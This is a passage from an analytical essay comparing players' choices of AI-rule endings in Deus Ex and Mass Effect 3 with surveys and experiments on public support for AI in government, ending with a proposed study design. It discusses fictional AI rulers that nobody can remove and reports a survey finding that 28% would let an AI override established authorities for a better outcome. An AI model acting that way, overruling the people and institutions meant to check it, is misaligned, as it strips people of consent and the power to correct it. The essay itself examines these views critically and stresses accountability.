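| The Straight Dope player in *Mass Effect 3*, for a Paragon's Control | Good motive and constancy |
| Lada in Siliconera, against Control | Constancy |
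| Lada in Siliconera, against Synthesis | Consent |
| Cross in Uncanny Magazine, against the whole choice | Consent |

Consent comes up often in discussions of Synthesis but rarely in discussions of Control. One player in fdbluth's thread rejected Synthesis after imagining how he would feel if he woke up part machine because "some guy" had willed it. He then chose Control without considering how he would feel about the same person commanding the Reapers. When players in these threads object that Control takes away free will, they usually mean the free will of the Reapers or other synthetics, as The Alexandrian's essayist did. People seem to notice a lack of consent much sooner when a decision affects their bodies than when it affects who governs them.

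Players and critics hardly mention accountability. PC Gamer complains that nobody elected the Illuminati, but its only objections to the Helios ending are that it involves a dictator, that the AI's motives are unknown and that the AI says "yes" too often. None of the players and critics in the table asks how the public could dismiss a merged Denton or an immortal Shepard. The closest thing to a check on their power is the Straight Dope player's promise that his Shepard would dismiss himself.

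Most of the arguments for and against these rulers are predictions about character: whether Helios is good, whether Denton survives the merger, whether Shepard changes over a thousand years. Nobody can check those predictions in advance, and they would matter much less if the people living under the ruler could vote it out. The games make this easy to overlook because they usually end soon after the new ruler takes power, before anybody has had time to want a different one, and because the player is the one the public might want to remove.

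## Do choices in games match what people think of AI in government?

As far as anyone can tell, choices in games match people's views of AI in government only loosely. Nobody seems to have asked the same people how they finished *Deus Ex* or *Mass Effect 3* and whether they would want an AI in government. The comparison therefore has to combine studies of whether players act on their own values with separate surveys and experiments in which people directly judge political decisions made by AI.

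### Whose values does a player act on?

A player may choose the ending she would want herself, the one her version of the hero would want, or just one with a scene she hasn't watched yet. We can learn much about her view of government from her choice only in the first case.

Most people seem to start out playing as themselves. In *Mirrored morality* (2012), 75 participants filled in a questionnaire about their moral values and then played the first act of *Fallout 3*. Weaver and Lewis recorded the sessions and coded the moral decisions. Most participants chose the moral option and treated the game's characters much as they would treat real people. Those who behaved badly felt guiltier but enjoyed themselves just as much.

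The questionnaire also predicted some of the differences between players. In Popular Science's *GameSci* (2012), Weaver gives the example of an authority figure who orders the player to do something that seems wrong. Players who valued authority over justice were more inclined to obey. So a broadly political attitude measured by a questionnaire can carry over into a game, although deciding whether to obey one order is very different from choosing a ruler for the world. The exceptions were mostly experienced players, who made whatever decision would strengthen their character. This is a problem for studying endings, because nearly everyone is an experienced player by the last hour of a trilogy.

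*You're Just Gonna Be Nice* (Lange, 2014) reports a survey of 1,067 gamers on how they approach moral choices. Of those who usually play a game once, 65% said they always or usually do what they would do in real life. Of those who play more than once, 80% said the same about their first playthrough. Together, the players who gave these answers make up about three-quarters of the respondents. Lange recruited the sample through Twitter, Reddit and a gaming blog, 88% were men, and only 1% said they leave games unfinished, so the respondents don't represent players in general. They probably do resemble the devoted players who reach the Catalyst.

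Among people who replay games, 63% play the good path first and only 9% the evil one, but on the second playthrough 49% play evil and 16% good. Many told Lange that they replay to see what they missed, or what other choices would have led to. A later choice can therefore go almost directly against what a player believes. She may pick Helios on her second visit to Area 51 because she turned it down on her first. *Do You Feel Like a Hero Yet?* argues more generally that moral decisions in games have more to do with locking and unlocking content.

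Playing a role is harder to separate from playing as oneself. For *Playing a Better Me*, Consalvo, Busch and Jong (2016) interviewed about two dozen players in 2012, and they describe them as people who "rehearse their ethos" in games. As the title suggests, players may choose as an improved version of themselves. A player who wishes she were braver might send Shepard to die for Synthesis, and that choice would reveal her ideal of heroism but hardly anything about her politics. The researchers also found that a game's length and the way it presents the hero push players in particular directions.

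*Mass Effect* players may not have been thinking about authority at all. *A massively moral game?* surveyed 138 people on how much weight they gave to different moral concerns and whether they had followed the Paragon or the Renegade path on their first time through the series. Only concern about harm and care predicted the path, while attitudes to authority, which would matter most for a question about rulers, did not. A sample of 138 would often miss a correlation weaker than about 0.24, and the survey covered the whole path rather than the ending. Still, the result fits the reasons players gave for their endings, which had far more to do with who would die or be changed than with who would govern.

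Games may reveal people's values better than questionnaires do. In *Beyond Value Elicitation* (2025), researchers observed people in a role-playing game that involved a GPT language model. They argue that play can bring out values people never state, because players have to act, explain themselves and sometimes change their minds. Trust or distrust in institutions directly affected some participants' moral choices. Someone who tells a pollster that she believes in democracy, but then lets Helios govern the world because she imagines a parliament full of fools, may have learned something about herself. But a count of endings doesn't include players' reasons, which the researchers could hear during play.

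### What the endings build in

Even a first-time player who chooses entirely as herself can only answer the question that the designers set. Several features of these endings push her one way or the other:

| Feature | Where it appears | Which way it pushes |
|---|---|---|
| A guaranteed good result | The peaceful epilogues of Control and Synthesis; the healed world of *Invisible War* | Towards machine rule, for players who know or assume the result |
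| Terrible alternatives | A dark age, a secret elite, the death of the geth | Towards machine rule |
| The hero gains the power | Denton in Helios, Shepard in Control | Mostly towards it, because players trust their own hero; away from it if they want the hero to live |
| One person decides for everybody | Every ending in both games | Towards it, because no option has the public's consent and so the machine looks no worse than the rest |
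| A hard-to-unlock option that looks best | Synthesis | Towards Synthesis, and so away from both Control and Destroy |
| A long war against the machines | The Reapers | Away from any ending that spares them |

Almost every entry in the table that applies to *Deus Ex* favours Helios. *Mass Effect 3* is less clear-cut, because the player has spent three games trying to kill the Reapers and may lose Shepard by sparing them.

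The biggest difference between a game and real politics is the guarantee of a good outcome. Someone who would never trust a real government with total surveillance can accept it in a story where she knows it will turn out fine. John Walker's choice to merge with Helios was much like this, so it doesn't show whether he would accept imperfect machine rule, which is the only kind anyone is likely to be offered.

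Having one person decide for everybody affects players' choices less visibly. Voters who care about consent can normally favour the candidate who has it, but no ending in these games has it, so players who care about consent have to choose on other grounds, such as how many people die. Synthesis is a partial exception because it intrudes on people's bodies, where players quickly notice the lack of consent.

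The series' moral colours may also bias players' choices. Malcolm Ryan, Paul Formosa and colleagues at Macquarie University tested the effect of similar labels with *The Great Fire*, a game they built that labels each choice as good or evil and keeps a running total on a meter. They compared three versions of the meter with a version of the game that had none. According to Science in Public's *How good or evil are you when gaming?*, players mostly ignored the meter when the right choice was obvious. Labelling it good to rob a homeless person didn't persuade players to do it, though about 10% did it anyway. When a choice was morally ambiguous, the meter could sway them, especially if its other labels had seemed sensible.

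The end of *Mass Effect 3* meets these conditions. By then the colours have been a mostly reliable guide for three games, the choice is highly ambiguous, and Control is in Paragon blue. If the Macquarie results carry over, Control's 17% should have been even lower without the blue.

### Asking people directly

Surveys avoid the influence of a game's plot, such as the Reaper threat in *Mass Effect*, but they have their own biases, and their results vary enormously with the wording. The best-known figures come from IE University in Spain. Its *One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians* (2019), based on a survey in eight countries, reported that a quarter of Europeans would prefer an AI to make important decisions about running their country.

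In a later survey, the figure doubled. Researchers asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an AI with access to people's data. NBC Washington reports that 51% of Europeans and 75% of Chinese respondents were in favour, while 60% of Americans were opposed. IE University announced that one in two Europeans wanted to "replace national MPs with robots". That goes further than the proposal in the survey, which would leave some human members in parliament, and they could presumably outvote the AI or switch it off.

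The fuller wording is more of a problem. In the version Pérez-Ortiz gives in *Will AI replace policymakers?*, the algorithm would use people's data "to maximise your interests", so the result is again guaranteed. Anyone who accepts that premise has little reason to say no, apart from a principled attachment to elections or a worry about privacy. The country figures are also rough. If the 11 samples were equal in size, each had about 250 people, and a percentage for a single country could be off by six points in either direction.

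Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025), in *Democracy by algorithm?*, promised less and got a much colder answer. In November 2024 they ran online surveys in Britain and Japan, with samples that matched each country's population by age, gender and political orientation. They asked how far people would support two uses of AI in politics over the next few years, on a scale from 1 ("Do not support at all") to 5 ("Support completely"). The averages were:

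| Use of AI | UK (990 people) | Japan (2,117 people) |
|---|---|---|
| "AI supporting parliamentarians to take better decisions" | 2.12 | 2.48 |
| "AI or robots taking decisions for politicians" | 1.40 | 2.21 |

All four averages are below the midpoint of 3. Nearly four in five British respondents gave the second idea the lowest possible score. The phrase "or robots" probably lowered the scores because it makes people picture robots as ministers, so this question may lean against machine rule as much as IE University's leans towards it. But it doesn't assume that the decisions would be good.

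In the same survey, distrust of the government did not go with wanting AI to replace politicians in either Japan or Britain, which undermines the popular explanation that people want AI to govern because they despise politicians. In Japan, people who trusted the government more were also more willing to let AI help politicians or replace them. In Britain, people who trusted the government more were more supportive of AI assistance, but trust made no clear difference to support for replacement. In both countries, fear of AI lowered support for both uses, and believing that AI is beneficial raised it. If players resemble these respondents, someone who picks Helios is more likely to be optimistic about technology than disgusted with politicians.

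The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asks a milder question in its Global Dialogues, a series of international surveys. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports that in the fourth round, with 1,052 participants from 68 countries, nearly 38% said AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives. The figure was almost the same in the ninth round, at 36.6% of 1,103 participants from 69 countries.

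The project's end-of-year review, *Democracy and AI*, gives a much higher figure of 58% for the share who think AI could make better decisions. But in the 2026 report quoted in CleanTechnica's *Study Suggests People Trust AI More That Government And Social Media* (2026), 58% is the share who trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives, and 37% is the share who think AI could make better decisions. The review has most likely attached the trust figure to the wrong question. The difference matters, because trusting a chatbot more than a politician may mean only that the chatbot gives direct answers about things like tax forms.

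The 37% who think AI would decide better were judging its competence, not its right to rule. The review also reports a figure closer to support for machine rule: 28% agreed that an AI should override established rules or authorities if it calculates a better outcome. If similar people answered both questions, at least a quarter of those who think AI would decide better don't want it to overrule anybody. For the rest, at most three-quarters, better decisions may be enough to justify overruling people. They are a sizeable minority of the public, and they are the people who would support Helios.

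People also distinguish between an AI and its owner. Agnew, the project's research director, reports that 36.9% distrust AI companies but only 15.5% distrust AI chatbots. Players of these games mostly don't have to consider an owner. By the time Denton merges with Helios, the organisation that built it has lost control of it, and no company owns the Catalyst. A real AI in government would have a supplier with shareholders and a contract to renew. Someone could happily merge with Helios and still oppose any AI government she is likely to see, because of the company that would supply it.

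### Advice, joint decisions and sole rule

People accept AI in politics more readily when humans share the decision. In the clearest experiment, reported in *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union*, Starke and Lünich (2020) presented each of 572 people with one of three ways of making EU decisions: politicians alone, an AI alone, or both together. Participants then judged the legitimacy of its participation (input), process (throughput) and results (output).

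Participants rated politicians deciding alone highest on participation. On process and results, the researchers found no difference between politicians alone and politicians working with an AI. Participants tended to regard an AI that decided alone as illegitimate.

*With AI through the energy crisis?* (Lünich, Roth and Starke, 2026) also compared purely human decisions with joint ones, this time in energy policy. People again considered purely human decisions slightly more legitimate as regards participation, and the researchers could detect no difference in process or results. They also tested whether presenting the energy problem as a security threat would make people more willing to accept a machine's help, but it had no statistically significant effect. Both games also set their choice in an emergency, but a fleet exterminating humanity is much more frightening than the energy problem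 that participants read about.

Respondents in Britain and Japan also rated AI assistance higher than AI decisions, by an average of 0.72 points in Britain and 0.27 in Japan. Even so, almost half of the British respondents gave assistance the lowest score. After Pickering and colleagues adjusted for other attitudes, British respondents with a university degree were more favourable than others to AI assistance and less favourable to AI taking over. This suggests that the more educated respondents distinguished more sharply between the two.

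A merged Denton combines a human mind with an AI and remembers being a person, but for the public he is much closer to the AI that decides alone than to a joint decision. In the experiments, the humans who share a decision with AI are politicians who still hold office and whom voters can dismiss. Denton holds no office, and nobody can dismiss him after the merger.

No ending in *Deus Ex* or *Mass Effect 3* gives an elected government an AI adviser. Everett comes closest, since he wants to keep Helios as a tool, but he would use it to rule in secret. The games therefore leave out the arrangement people find easiest to accept, and players who would have chosen it appear in the figures under a different choice.

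Pickering and colleagues describe a British experiment by Horvath and colleagues (2023), in which people were more supportive of AI in public services when it was accurate and transparent and they could appeal against its decisions. They also cite König (2023), who found that people who judge a democracy mainly by its results are more open to AI in politics, while those who value participation or liberal safeguards are more sceptical. Bentham's heirs and Rousseau's are divided in the same way. The same division should separate Helios's supporters from its opponents, but no one has tested this.

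### Questions from an android

The French studio Quantic Dream asked players directly about machines in *Detroit: Become Human* (2018), a game in which androids demand equal rights with humans. An android called Chloe greets players in the main menu and offers them a survey. Quantic Dream's *How Chloe Became Human* (2021) explains that the survey has 13 optional questions, the last three of which appear only after the player finishes the game, and that it has collected millions of anonymous answers.

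GamingPH's *Detroit Become Human Survey Results* (2018) recorded the answers to the first ten questions as they stood on 21 June 2018. Five of them concern androids or the risks and prospects of machines:

| Question, in short | Yes | No | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could technology become a threat to mankind? | 72% | 18% | 10% |
| Would you let a machine operate on you in an emergency? | 73% | 11% | 16% |
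| Could machines develop consciousness one day? | 71% | 13% | 16% |
| Would you consider a relationship with an android that looks human? | 65% | 17% | 18% |
| Would you let an android look after your children? | 50% | 24% | 26% |

None of the ten questions is about government. The closest is about whether people would let a machine operate on them in an emergency. If the same people also answered the question about technology threatening mankind, at least 45% think it could and would still accept the surgery (72 + 73 − 100). These views are compatible, because the patient agrees to the operation, which has a limited purpose and an end. Support drops to 50% for childcare, which puts someone other than the respondent at risk, just as a hero who merges with Helios puts everyone at risk. The questions also differ in other ways, such as the surgery being an emergency, but the drop is what one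 would expect if people are more willing to risk their own safety than other people's.

The respondents had bought a game about sympathetic androids, and an android with a human face asked them the questions. The results were much the same before the release, when only journalists and online personalities had played. CGMagazine's *In-game Survey Gives Glimpse at Acceptance to Robot Filled Future* reported that 79% of this earlier group would accept the operation and 50% would accept the android babysitter.

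At the end of the game, Chloe asks to leave. The player can let her go or keep her and erase her memory. Quantic Dream reports that a large majority let her go. Many of them did what they thought was right but then complained that she was gone, and the studio released a patch that brings her back after a while.

They were also being kind to a machine, which seems to come easily to players. *Moral Minds in Gaming* coded the decisions in *Detroit* and analysed worldwide statistics on players' choices. Players tended to act morally, and were more likely to do so under time pressure or when nonhuman characters were involved. The same kindness could have led some *Mass Effect* players to reject Destroy, which wouldn't mean they wanted a machine in charge.

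### A study that could separate the causes

Researchers could remove most of these biases by building their own game, as the Macquarie team did. It might take an hour to play and concern a city that is recovering from a plague. At the end, the player would choose between keeping the elected council and installing a new ruler. The council would have to work properly, since so many players have chosen a machine mainly to avoid something worse. The game would randomly vary three things about the ruler:

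1. Consent. Either the residents have approved the ruler in a referendum, or nobody has asked them.
2. Removability. Either the residents can dismiss the ruler by a vote every four years, or nobody can.
3. Who rules. It could be an AI alone, an AI merged with the player's own hero, an AI merged with a stranger whom the residents respect, or a human being without any AI.

That makes 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 versions, and each participant would see only one. Over fifty years, deaths, incomes and crime would be the same in every version and under the council. Participants would learn this before choosing. No option would have a colour, a score requirement or an achievement, and the hero would survive in every ending.

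The merged stranger tests what the missing Bob Page ending might have tested. If players accept a merger with their own hero much more often than one with a respected stranger, they are trusting themselves rather than the arrangement. The human ruler is just as important. If players reject a human ruler nobody can dismiss as often as they reject an AI that nobody can dismiss, they object mainly to unchecked power rather than to AI.

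If the experiment guarantees that a ruler will govern well for fifty years, players who care only about results should not mind whether they can remove the ruler. Players who still prefer a removable ruler may value the power of removal for its own sake, or they may not believe the guarantee, so the researchers would have to ask them. A second round could replace the guarantee with a one-in-ten chance that the ruler goes bad. Any extra support for removability would then measure its value as insurance.

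The study would need about 390 people for each of the four rulers, or nearly 1,600 in all, to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference of ten percentage points between two rulers with support near one half. Testing whether removability matters ten points more for an AI than for a human would take about 6,300 people in all, because it compares two differences, each with its own error.

Before the epilogue, players would say whether the new ruler has a right to rule and, separately, whether they expect it to govern well, since surveys often combine the two. They would also say whether they had chosen as themselves, as their character or out of curiosity. Some weeks before playing, as part of a longer questionnaire, they would have answered the two questions that Pickering and colleagues asked in Britain and Japan. If those answers predicted the endings picked by players who said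 they chose as themselves, figures like BioWare's would deserve more attention as evidence of political opinion. If they did not, it would be safer to read the figures as a record of what people like to see happen in stories.
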